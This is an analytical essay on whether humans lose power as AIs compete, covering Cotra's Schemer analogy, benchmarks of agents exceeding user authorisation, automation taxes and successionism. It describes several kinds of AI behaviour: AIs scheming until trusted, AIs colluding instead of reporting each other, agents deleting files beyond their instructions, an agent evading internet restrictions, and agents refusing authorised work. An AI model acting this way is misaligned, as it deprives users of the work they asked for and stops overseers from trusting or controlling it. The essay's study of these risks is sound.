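Competition also gives AIs some reason to check their successors. An AI that makes successors carelessly may end up competing with them, and rivals that can't trust their own successors may be slow to make any. So the most competitive AIs would probably do some checking, but it could still be less than people need.

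The hardest case for Carlsmith is an AI with locust-like values, one that wants growth and resource consumption for their own sake. He imagines AIs spreading from galaxy to galaxy, where such an AI might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. If the next galaxy is ten million light years away and the human side travels at 80% of the speed of light, the journey takes 12.5 million years. A rival that is 1% faster arrives about 124,000 years earlier, leaving it plenty of time to burn that galaxy too.

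The human side could also burn galaxies and expand just as fast, but it would destroy the galaxies it wanted to use. Strategy stealing fails here because the rival loses nothing it values when it burns them. People could hope to reach an agreement with a paperclip maximiser, since it also wants to use galaxies and would prefer that neither side burned them. An AI that simply likes to grow would not have that reason to agree.

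How much people would lose depends on whether an AI that reaches a galaxy first can easily defend it. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith thinks there is about an 80% chance that it can, because an attacker has to send everything it needs across enormous distances. If it can, AIs with locust-like values could take only the places they reached first. But the most efficient structures in space might be hard to defend, and then even a small lead in speed or weapons could be decisive.

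Carlsmith admits that he makes his argument easier by choosing the most troublesome possible rival. An actual rival may have moral constraints or vulnerable dependants of its own. Locust-like values matter only if somebody creates an AI with them or competition gradually produces one. He thinks competition pushes in that direction, because agents that come to value money or territory for its own sake may gain slightly on those that want it for something else. Preventing such AIs from arising or growing powerful is the obvious remedy, but it would mean that competition was no longer free.

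### Choosing a manager one cannot judge

The argument so far depends on people knowing which AIs are working for them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains why they might not. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire somebody to run the company, invest his money and bring him up. Because the prize is so large, many people apply. Some are Saints, who really want to help him. Some are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases him in the short term. Others are Schemers, who want his money and power for themselves.

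He could ask each candidate to explain their plans, but he wouldn't know a good plan from a bad one that sounded good. He could choose someone who makes decisions the way he would, but a company run like that would soon fail. He could give each candidate a trial and hire whoever made him happiest or put the most money in his bank account. But a Sycophant might well be hired that way, and a Schemer could behave perfectly until the trial ended. By the time he was old enough to see his mistake, he might have no money or power left.

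Cotra argues that a test can fail even when every answer looks right. If 10 Saints, 60 Sycophants and 30 Schemers all pass, the heir still has only a 10% chance of hiring a Saint. Similarly, developers reward an AI for behaving well, but several motives could produce the same behaviour. An AI that gives financial advice might learn to help its customers or to put them into frauds that report wonderful returns, and either would please them for a while.

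The hiring analogy may be too pessimistic, because developers train the AI rather than just choosing from a pool of applicants. Cotra reports that optimists expect training to produce something close to what the developers intended. Optimists also doubt that AIs will have long-term goals, and expect developers to practise on weaker AIs before they have to trust stronger ones. Pessimists reply that training will favour planning ahead because it is useful for difficult work, and that developers may have only a couple of years between the first AIs that scheme and AIs powerful enough to decide the future.

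People might also use AIs to supervise one another. If each of two managers independently has a 30% chance of being a Schemer, the chance that both are is only 9%. But two AIs from the same developer, with similar training, could easily have the same fault, and then the second adds little protection. Even AIs with different goals might prefer sharing the child's company to reporting each other.

Even a good AI manager could end up in control, simply because people leave more and more decisions to it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* warns that AIs may also take over some decisions that nobody delegated to them.

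AI Impacts also gives the good counterargument that people already own software far superior to them and don't seem to have lost power by using it. A navigation program has much better information about the roads than any driver and picks every turn, but the driver still chooses where to go. She would notice if it took her to the wrong town, and she could delete it.

The counterargument works as long as people choose the aims, can recognise failure and can switch to something else. These conditions are harder to meet when an AI manages a pension or a country's defence. A saver may not discover for thirty years that her AI invested badly, and an army that has dismissed its human planners cannot quickly do without the AI that replaced them. Ordinary software shows that a tool's greater ability doesn't by itself take power away from its owner, but it is weak evidence that owners keep that power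 when they can no longer judge the results.

### Whether agents stay within their instructions

In tests, today's AI agents often do more than their users allowed, even when nobody is trying to trick them.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent which of her emails she could delete. The agent makes a list but also deletes some of the emails. She loses nothing important, but she had only asked for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of this sort and ran them with four AI models. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it.

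Having the agents reason more barely changed how often they overstepped, which was 19.3% of runs with less reasoning and 19.1% with more. They overstepped slightly more often when the extra action caused no direct harm, which suggests that they had learned to avoid damage better than they had learned to respect the user's decisions. Ordinary pressures, such as those in the user's own instructions or files, led to more overstepping than malicious messages did.

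Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether agents that write and run code do more than the user asked. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and some agents delete the only copy of important passwords along with the rubbish. The design of the product mattered most. Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in a product that stops to ask before continuing, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in more permissive products. Clear instructions also helped a lot. One agent never overstepped when the user spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the user didn't.

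An agent may cross even a clear boundary if that is the only way to succeed. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks that they could complete only by crossing limits the user had set. The agents crossed those limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

The researchers chose situations likely to make agents overstep, so these rates don't measure how often agents do so in everyday use. The rates also don't show that the agents have goals of their own. Most of the failures look like those of an overeager assistant. But even a low rate produces many failures when people delegate a lot.

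Having agents ask first seems to help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, although this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. Asking also takes time. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and asks about a tenth of them, and each answer takes five minutes, its owner will spend more than eight hours a day answering. A rival that never asks doesn't have to wait. The attention an owner must give is therefore part of the alignment tax, and that part grows as AIs get faster.

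Making agents more cautious can also make them less useful. *DelegationBench* (2026) reviews studies in which AIs often refused or delayed work that the user had authorised, because it looked risky. Li and Zhao would instead limit what an agent can do, by giving it access only to what the task requires. This works well for an agent that tidies a folder and doesn't need the password file, but less well for an AI that is supposed to compete with powerful rivals on somebody's behalf, because it may need her money, her contacts and the freedom to act before she has approved each step.

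### Who would have a loyal AI

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the biggest reason for hope is AIs that are truly aligned with people and can forecast what will be good for them. Such AIs could help people choose what to believe and keep their governments under control, but he doubts that governments would let everyone have one.

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help its user build a bomb, but it is harder to say whether it should help him write hateful speeches, organise a very effective protest or bring down a government he has good reasons to oppose. Duvenaud expects that a government would not tolerate AIs that could effectively organise people against it. The government might keep AIs that do whatever it says and leave everyone else with what he calls "hobbled civilian versions". The strategy-stealing assumption would then fail for most people, however much they owned, because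 their AIs would not be allowed to copy the most effective methods of gaining power.

A government has legitimate reasons for some of these restrictions, since an AI that helps anyone do anything would also help terrorists. But it would be hard to write a rule that stopped attacks on the public without giving officials a way to stop their political opponents. Independent courts might help prevent such abuse, but only if they still had power over the government.

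If the answer works, it protects people roughly in proportion to what they already have. Strategy stealing preserves shares among people as well as between people and AIs. If a tenth of humanity owns nearly everything when AIs take over the competing, loyal AIs will help that tenth keep it. People without property would have nothing for an AI to invest. A loyal AI could still give them legal advice or help them organise, but its opponents might be able to afford a million times as much computing. The owners' loyal AIs would look after other people only if the owners wanted them to.

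People without property would therefore do best to get some early. If governments gave them a tenth of the world's resources before the competition began, and their AIs were as good as anyone else's, they could expect to keep about that share.

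## The answer that competition will be restrained

A government able to distribute property before the competition began might also restrain the competition. It could forbid companies from replacing certain workers, tax them for doing so, or limit how fast anyone builds more capable AIs. Companies that kept people would then stop losing customers to companies that didn't, so the third premise, that groups which decline to replace people shrink or give in, would be false. Depending on what the government restricted, this could protect any of the five things people might lose, including wages, which neither property nor loyal AIs would save.

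National governments already restrain competition between companies. No factory gains an edge by employing children if the police will close any factory that does. But nobody can close down a government that breaks the rules, so competition between states is harder to restrain. According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination among many states, or technology that strongly favours defenders could prevent an evolutionary future, meaning a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

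### A world government

A world government would be the only body entitled to use force, so it could ban a practice everywhere at once. No state could then gain by adopting what the others had given up.

Assadi thinks such a government could arise by consent or by conquest. Very different countries already regulate human cloning in much the same way, and Hanson has suggested that national elites might gradually merge into a global one that acted like a government. Conquest could follow if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi says that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95%. That figure seems too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same gain would take a country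 from 15% to about 76%, though even that might be enough for conquest.

On the other hand, several countries might speed up at the same time, and nuclear weapons let weak states resist strong ones. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but nobody can safely invade it. Existing international bodies rely mostly on persuasion and rewards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can refuse to help a country with nuclear power if it suspects a weapons programme, but it has no army. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to stay in power to keep competition restrained.

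### Agreements among rivals

Rivals can sometimes restrain one another without a ruler over them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one spot a day, so everybody got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rota themselves. States did something similar when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

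Agreements like these can end a negative-sum dynamic, which is competition whose result every participant likes less than some available alternative. The usual example is an arms race, in which two hostile states both double their armies and end up poorer and no safer.

Hanson described a much larger case in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which colonists race to claim space and waste resources to travel faster. Suppose two groups of colonists would get 100 galaxies each, whether both raced or neither did. Travelling slowly uses up 10% of each galaxy, and racing uses up 60%. Each group is left with the equivalent of 90 galaxies if neither races, and 40 if both do. They may race anyway, because a group that didn't would lose most of its galaxies to the other. A speed limit that both could enforce would more than double what each has left.

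An AI with locust-like values would not be satisfied with any speed limit, because it wants the race itself. It might still agree to a border if it could lose territory in a war. A ruler who enjoys conquest for its own sake presents the same problem on Earth.

Even rivals who would all gain from an agreement may fail to reach one. Assadi gives two reasons, drawn from the political scientist James Fearon. The first is that rivals hide their strength. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them. The second is that nobody can enforce states' promises. If two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory, they could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the land. But the land would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest.

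Technology might make agreements easier to keep. States could deposit money that they would forfeit for breaking a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But they would have to trust the robots. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads properly but secretly approved fakes. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid this problem by reading one another's code. Assadi replies that if those AIs resemble today's, their code may be about as hard to read as a human brain.

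Greater wealth might also help. A rich person usually cares less about one more dollar than a poor person does, so rich rivals have less reason to risk a fight over it. Assadi warns that this is a fact about present human psychology. An AI that always wanted more would be no easier to bargain with when it was rich.

### A strong advantage for defenders

People can ignore their competitors if nobody can attack them successfully. Until ships improved, farmers couldn't reach some remote islands, and Assadi suggests that the sea protected the foragers of the Andaman Islands in this way. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing can travel between them. A group with unusual values that was willing to wait could compete hard until it was safe, then live as it liked.

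Nobody knows whether future weapons will favour defenders. Even if they do, this condition would help people on Earth the least of the three. Defences keep out foreigners, but the AIs that compete with people for jobs would already be working in the same offices. A country with strong defences could survive and keep control of its own affairs while its own companies went on replacing workers.

### How likely restraint is

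Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Write *G* for a world government, *C* for strong coordination and *D* for a strong defensive advantage. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government appears. Without one, there is a 50% chance that coordination fails too, and without either, a 70% chance that defenders have no strong advantage. Then

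$$P(\text{evolutionary future})\ge P(\text{no }G)\,P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }G)\,P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }G,\text{no }C)=0.6\times0.5\times0.7=0.21.$$

The true chance could be higher than 21%, because a world government might collapse or never use its power to restrain anybody.

The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is *certain* if all three conditions are absent. If the probability is only 80%, the bound drops to about 17%. Assadi himself gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and competition hasn't forced them to stop, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions seem to hurt their economies. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary and exists because technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out the less efficient customs of any one period. If progress slowed,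 competition would have time to do so.

The bound also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AIs first. If that chance is 10%, the bound falls from 21% to 19%.

Assadi concludes that only someone very confident about the three conditions can dismiss an evolutionary future. But moderate confidence in each is enough. If each condition has an 80% chance of appearing, even after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at most 0.8%. However, 80% at every step looks optimistic, because the failures are probably correlated. If states distrust one another too much to form a world government, they will also find it hard to agree on a treaty.

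The bound also does not measure the chance that people are left behind. Most people might enjoy a future that competition produced without anyone choosing it, or lose everything in one that a dictator deliberately chose.

### Whether firms automate more than suits them

A country already has a government that could end a negative-sum dynamic within its borders. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that automation may be such a dynamic. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces what people can spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

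Take ten identical firms. A worker does a task for $100 and an AI does it for $60. A worker who loses $100 in wages makes up a quarter of it from other sources, and would have spent 80% of her wages on the ten firms' products. Replacing her at one task therefore costs the firms together

$$\ell=\lambda(1-\eta)\,w=0.8\times0.75\times100=60$$

dollars in sales, where *w* is the wage, *η* the share of lost income that she makes up and *λ* the share of income that she spends on these products. The firm that replaced her saves $40 and loses only its own tenth of the sales, or $6, so it comes out $34 ahead. The other nine firms lose $54 between them. If all ten do the same, each saves $40 and loses $60. Their owners are then $20 worse off per task, and the workers have lost their wages too. But a firm that held back alone would lose $54 in sales because of the others and save nothing.

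The firms cannot solve this by talking, because each one profits from replacing workers whatever the others do. Suppose seven of them made a binding pact. Each automated task would cost the seven a combined $42 in lost sales, more than the $40 it saves, so they would keep their workers. The other three would still automate. If the pact couldn't be enforced, each member could gain $34 per task by breaking it, and its partners might not find out, since firms can't easily see how much work their rivals have automated.

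Several popular policies leave the incentive to automate in place. A basic income increases sales whether or not a firm automates, so automating still earns the firm an extra $34. A 50% tax on profits cuts this to $17, which is still a gain. Retraining helps more, because people with good new jobs keep spending, but it removes the problem only if they recover their whole income. Giving workers a share of profits also helps, although they spend some of that money elsewhere.

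Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax equal to the harm that each firm does to the others. With *N* firms, it is

$$\tau=\ell\left(1-\frac1N\right)=60\times0.9=54$$

dollars for each automated task. The $34 gain becomes a $20 loss, and the firms keep their workers. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such charges for harms like pollution. The revenue could pay for retraining, which would reduce the lost sales and so the tax that was needed.

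However, the tax in this example protects jobs only while an AI costs more than $40 per task. Below that price, firms save more than they lose in sales even when all of them automate, so they would pay the tax and replace the workers. An AI that costs almost nothing will always save firms more than they lose, because workers can't spend more of their wages than they earn. Falk and Tsoukalas set the tax to maximise the firms' joint profits, and note that a government that also cared about workers would want less automation. Their tax could slow the loss of wages on the way to AGI, but a government that wanted to preserve wages afterwards would need a much higher one.

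The model also doesn't fully account for where the money goes. Finviz quotes MacDonell, who objects to a similar scenario on the grounds that production creates income for somebody, who will probably spend it. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the firms' owners would have to spend enough to replace the lost sales, and in the example they can't spend $60 out of a $40 saving. But the model covers only one sector and doesn't follow the $60 that the firm pays for the AI. The AI company's staff, suppliers and shareholders may spend much of that money too, though perhaps on data centres and luxuries rather than groceries. The trap is therefore more convincing for firms that sell to ordinary workers than for a whole economy.

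A central bank could also encourage spending by cutting interest rates. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that rate cuts would help prevent a financial crisis but couldn't create new tasks for people or restore labour's share of income. Falk and Tsoukalas also count dollars rather than goods, and admit that this understates what consumers gain when better AI lowers prices.

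It is uncertain even whether policy should discourage or encourage automation. If replaced workers found *better-paid* jobs, they would spend more, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue that any fixed policy is too fragile while nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. The sign of the trap would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, and Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale needed for it.

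A tax on automation would be hard to run. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions scholars who doubt that anyone can define or administer one. For example, a new company that has always done its accounts with AI has replaced nobody, but it competes with companies that employ bookkeepers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that, in a model economy, a 15% tax on robots is easy to collect but misses most of the profit from AI, which companies can move abroad. This is a serious problem if a government needs the revenue, but less so if it mainly wants to discourage replacement, since it can tax the employer. An employer might also move the work abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

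They originally claimed that *only* such a tax could solve the problem. The abstract quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI* says just that a tax can. That claim is easier to defend, since a government could also limit automation directly. Unpopular Front finds the tax too mild and wants society to decide together how fast to automate. It also points out that countries push one another into the same race, and no government can tax them all.

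### What anyone agreed to in 2026

In September 2026 several of the people running that race said they wanted to slow it down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is not binding, and a company can take back its promise. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as one would expect of a company under competitive pressure.

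OpenAI went further and stopped some work. After one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access in September, the company said it would pause training and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. It also shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters. These decisions presumably cost it money, so a leading company can hold back for a while even when rivals might not. But OpenAI made the decisions itself and can reverse them.

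On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. This commits the two governments to talk but doesn't limit what either may build. Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which no court can enforce. President Trump, who also signed it, vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment doesn't oblige the companies to do anything.

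These steps are all about dangerous AI, so none of them restricts the replacement of workers. They still matter, because rivals who say openly that they would slow down if the others did are describing a competition that leaves them all worse off, and an agreement can end that kind of competition. Binding limits have grown out of weaker steps before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. But nine years is a very long time in AI, and copies of a program are harder to count than missile silos. On the evidence so far, short pauses by single companies are realistic, but there is little sign of a binding limit on the competition as a whole.

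### What restraint could cost

Whoever can stop everyone else from competing has enormous power. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning about a worldwide totalitarian state. Its subjects would have no freer country to flee to, or even to compare with their own. Its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anybody, and might prefer to, because new ideas could threaten them. Hanson adds that firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay as they age. Competitors replace a decaying firm, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it.

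Restraint could also make mistakes permanent. Values have changed partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that AIs need not die, and that people could copy them and reset any whose goals had drifted. A government that used such AIs to enforce its rules might preserve its values indefinitely. If the rulers of Europe had been able to do this in 1700, slavery might still be legal. A wiser government would leave later generations free to change the rules, but they might then allow unrestrained competition again.

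Slowing AI would also delay whatever good it does. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths. Those deaths would not justify hurrying if hurrying is likely to kill many more people, but anyone considering a pause should take them into account.

These dangers depend greatly on the kind of restraint. A tax on automation in one country does not create a world dictator, and countries can withdraw from a treaty, but these limits also make both measures weaker. Assadi thinks coordination may be more promising than a world government, but warns that either may achieve little. If competition shapes history as strongly as advocates of restraint claim, deliberate attempts to redirect it have probably had less effect than people like to think.

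### How long and how complete

How long restraint has to last depends on what it is for. A pause to give researchers time to align AIs can end when they succeed, and a pause to let governments give everybody some property can end when they have done so. But a limit on replacing people to protect their wages would have to last as long as people wanted to live on their pay, because AIs won't get worse at the work.

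How complete the restraint has to be depends on who the competitors are. If a country allowed only human nurses, none of its hospitals would be at a disadvantage to the others, since the rule would bind them all, and few patients would go abroad for robot care. But the rule would make the country poorer than it could have been. If its economy started out the same size as a neighbour's but grew one percentage point a year more slowly, it would be about 61% as large as the neighbour's after 50 years. The country could still keep its human nurses as long as the neighbour didn't attack it or buy up what it needed.

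Limits on weapons, or on AIs that speed up economic growth, have to cover nearly everyone. Suppose countries with 99% of the world's economy hold back and grow by 3% a year, while one country with the other 1% refuses. If AI lets that country double its economy every year, it matches all the others together in seven years. The others would have to act in the first few years, while they were still much stronger, and perhaps use force against a country that had attacked nobody.

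## The answer that replacement by AIs is acceptable

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AIs to replace humanity. A successionist can agree that people would lose their wages and their control, and eventually die out, but deny that this would be bad. Using force to stop a country's AIs would be hard to justify if they were going to make better use of the world than people would.

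The view has supporters inside the AI industry. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York where the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella asked what kind of AI would deserve to take over. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When a former congressman said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

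Successionists may be making any of three claims, and each needs more support than the one before.

- *A world of AIs could be as good as ours.* For this, it is enough that AIs can have good lives or be valuable in some other way.
- *Losing humanity would then be no loss overall.* This also requires that the value of the AIs' world makes up for everything that was valuable about people.
- *It would be permissible to bring this about.* This further requires that replacing people would not wrong them.

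Suppose another family could be as happy in a house as the family who lives there now. Even if they would be happier, and swapping the two families might increase total happiness, they would have no right to throw the present family out.

### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives a careful argument for replacement. It has four main premises.

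1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who those generations are.
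4. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could do more good if they supported artificial creatures with better lives.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them.

Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a more familiar duty. Most people think it would be wrong to heat the planet for a small gain today. But climate policy affects who meets whom, and so which people are born. The people who suffer in a hotter world would not have existed in a cooler one, so if their lives are worth living, heating the planet hasn't made them worse off. It must be wrong because it chooses a worse future over a better one. Shiller finds it hard to see why people should avoid lowering future well-being but have no reason to raise it. Nearly every large policy both helps and harms future people, so someone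 who counted only the harms could hardly support any of them.

A critic could explain the climate case instead by a duty to leave the world in good order for whoever inherits it. That duty doesn't require people to choose the heirs who would enjoy the world most. A couple should save for their children, but few people think the couple should adopt a more cheerful child instead of having their own.

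Shiller opposes force and doesn't ask anyone to die early. Instead, Shiller proposes that each generation could be smaller than the last, with the final humans having their artificial progeny for company. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation, and 8.2 billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to disappear. Shiller also allows that people may have a right to natural children. Without force, humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed. If 99% of people chose to have no children, the other 1% would still be 82 million people, and their descendants could fill the Earth again.

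Shiller considers three objections to replacing humans with artificial creatures. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whichever obstacles were good for them, and that nobody teaches children to waste money so that they will value solvency more later. The second is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller thinks building good minds from scratch will be easier than repairing human ones, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

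The argument from resources works only while space is scarce. Once AIs could use the rest of the solar system, they could have their utopia there, and removing humans would give them almost no extra resources.

Shiller accepts that anyone sure his conclusion is wrong has a reason to reject one of his premises. Rejecting one is more tempting given a footnote in which he says he thinks it about as plausible as his conclusion that people should eradicate *all* animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures, partly because wild animals suffer so much.

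### Children, progress and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec, another successionist, started from the idea that future machines would be our descendants. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he called them "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", and said people should give them every advantage and bow out when humans could no longer contribute. He thought people could feel about machines as parents often feel about their children, accepting that they will live differently and outlive them.

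But people also create companies, and few parents would want to leave everything to one. In a 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. An AI researcher at the New York symposium told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would live on because AIs had learned from human text. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs to share most human moral concepts for the same reason, and would give them some control of the future, as he would give it to children. But an AI could understand a moral concept without caring about it, the way a con man understands trust.

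Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees AIs succeeding humans as a natural step. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he gave four reasons to expect it: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He described the succession as a move from an age in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work to one in which minds design other minds. He said people could choose to be proud of the AIs as their offspring.

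Sutton's four reasons support the prediction that AIs will replace humans, which could be true even if the result were terrible. Death is inevitable too, but it is still worth using medicine to delay it. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is a demanding condition, because people can lose a competition without having agreed to the outcome.

In 2023 Hanson wrote that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, since all descendants change. A medieval peasant might be appalled by modern Europeans, and our biological descendants may eventually become as strange to us as AIs would be. Someone who accepts that prospect needs a reason to reject AIs in particular. In 2009 he also called our age a "dream time" of unusual ease, and argued that descendants living near subsistence could still have lives worth living.

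This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that AIs would have different values. But Hanson's comparison leaves out two differences. When values change over centuries, each generation can argue with the next and teach it, whereas AIs might replace people within a few decades. And our biological descendants will almost certainly be conscious, however odd they become, while AIs might not be.

Faggella wants people to hand over the world only to what he calls a worthy successor, one that is conscious and can keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether people should keep the flame if AIs could carry it further. In a conversation with the journalist Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter in January 2026, he also discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. The astronomer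 Martin Rees takes a similarly conditional position in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory.

Vox objects that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view, because value is always value *to* someone, and people are valuable to themselves. That gives people a reason not to step aside just because something better comes along. But it doesn't show that AIs would be worthless, because conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves too.

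### Whether anybody would be there

Bostrom described the worst case for successionism in his book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society of intricate structures and technological marvels in which no being is conscious or has any welfare that matters, and called it "a Disneyland with no children". If the successors were like this, their world probably couldn't be as good as ours, however rich it became.

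Shiller expects conscious machines because scientists are learning to copy what neurons do. If neurons produce everything people do, and artificial parts can do the same work, a machine with the right structure would act just as people do. He thinks there would then be considerable pressure to believe that it also had experiences. But he doesn't claim to prove this, and he calls doubt about whether anyone could ever know "very reasonable".

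Scientists disagree about what consciousness depends on. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many of its parts at once, which software could do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary digital computer would have hardly any consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared existing AIs with several leading theories. Assuming that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, they found that no existing AI was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical obstacle to building one.

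Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans in 2024 how likely it was that AIs with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's figures were 30% and 60%. Nobody knows how to settle the question, so these opinions mainly show that both groups are uncertain.

Asking an AI whether it is conscious wouldn't help much, because an AI trained on human text will have learned to talk about having an inner life, as people constantly do. Christiano worries that developers could make an AI like his automated PepsiCo much better than people at *seeming* human, so that anyone who doubted it would look like a monster.

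A simple calculation shows how dangerous it would be to treat this uncertainty as an ordinary gamble. Suppose that the resources that support one person could support *n* AIs whose lives would be equally good if they were conscious, and let *q* be the chance that they are. Replacing people increases expected value if

$$qn>1.$$

If *n* is 20, this is true whenever *q* is above 5%. Someone who cared only about expected value would therefore replace humanity even if there were a 94% chance that nobody would be there afterwards. Most people would refuse such a bet, especially since humanity could wait and try to find out more.

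### What competition would keep

Even if AIs could have wonderful lives, competition might produce AIs that don't. Carlsmith considers the extreme case of a world full of agents with locust-like values, who want growth and resources for their own sake. A demanding employer might give his staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive. Carlsmith suggests that hypercompetition could similarly remove consciousness, joy, beauty and concern for the weak wherever they didn't help agents compete. Where power and goodness differ, selection for power tends to separate them, even if they used to go together.

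If half of all AIs were conscious, and consciousness lowered their annual growth rate by one percentage point without helping them compete, then after 1,000 years the unconscious AIs would outnumber the conscious ones by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to one. A smaller reduction would only delay this.

A world of AIs could also be worse than a world with no conscious beings, because the AIs might suffer. Pain probably evolved because it makes animals avoid injury. If suffering were an efficient way to make an AI avoid damage, competition would not select against it.

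But Carlsmith also thinks people may judge such a world too harshly. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and go on learning, so they would not be mindless. Any mind that can model itself and reflect on what it is doing might be conscious, in which case competition couldn't remove consciousness without making the mind stupid. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants. Rivals would sometimes need to cooperate, which might preserve something like friendship. Competitors might also keep adapting to one another, as species do, and produce a varied world rather than copies of one creature.

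He finds some of these hopes less convincing. Some people say that whatever works well is beautiful, but he doesn't find missiles especially beautiful. Cooperation rewards kindness to useful allies, not to the weak, and there would still be wars. He compares the possible result to wild nature, about which people also disagree. A cod lays millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two survive to adulthood. Nature contains plenty of beauty and some pleasure, but one would hesitate to design a world that way.

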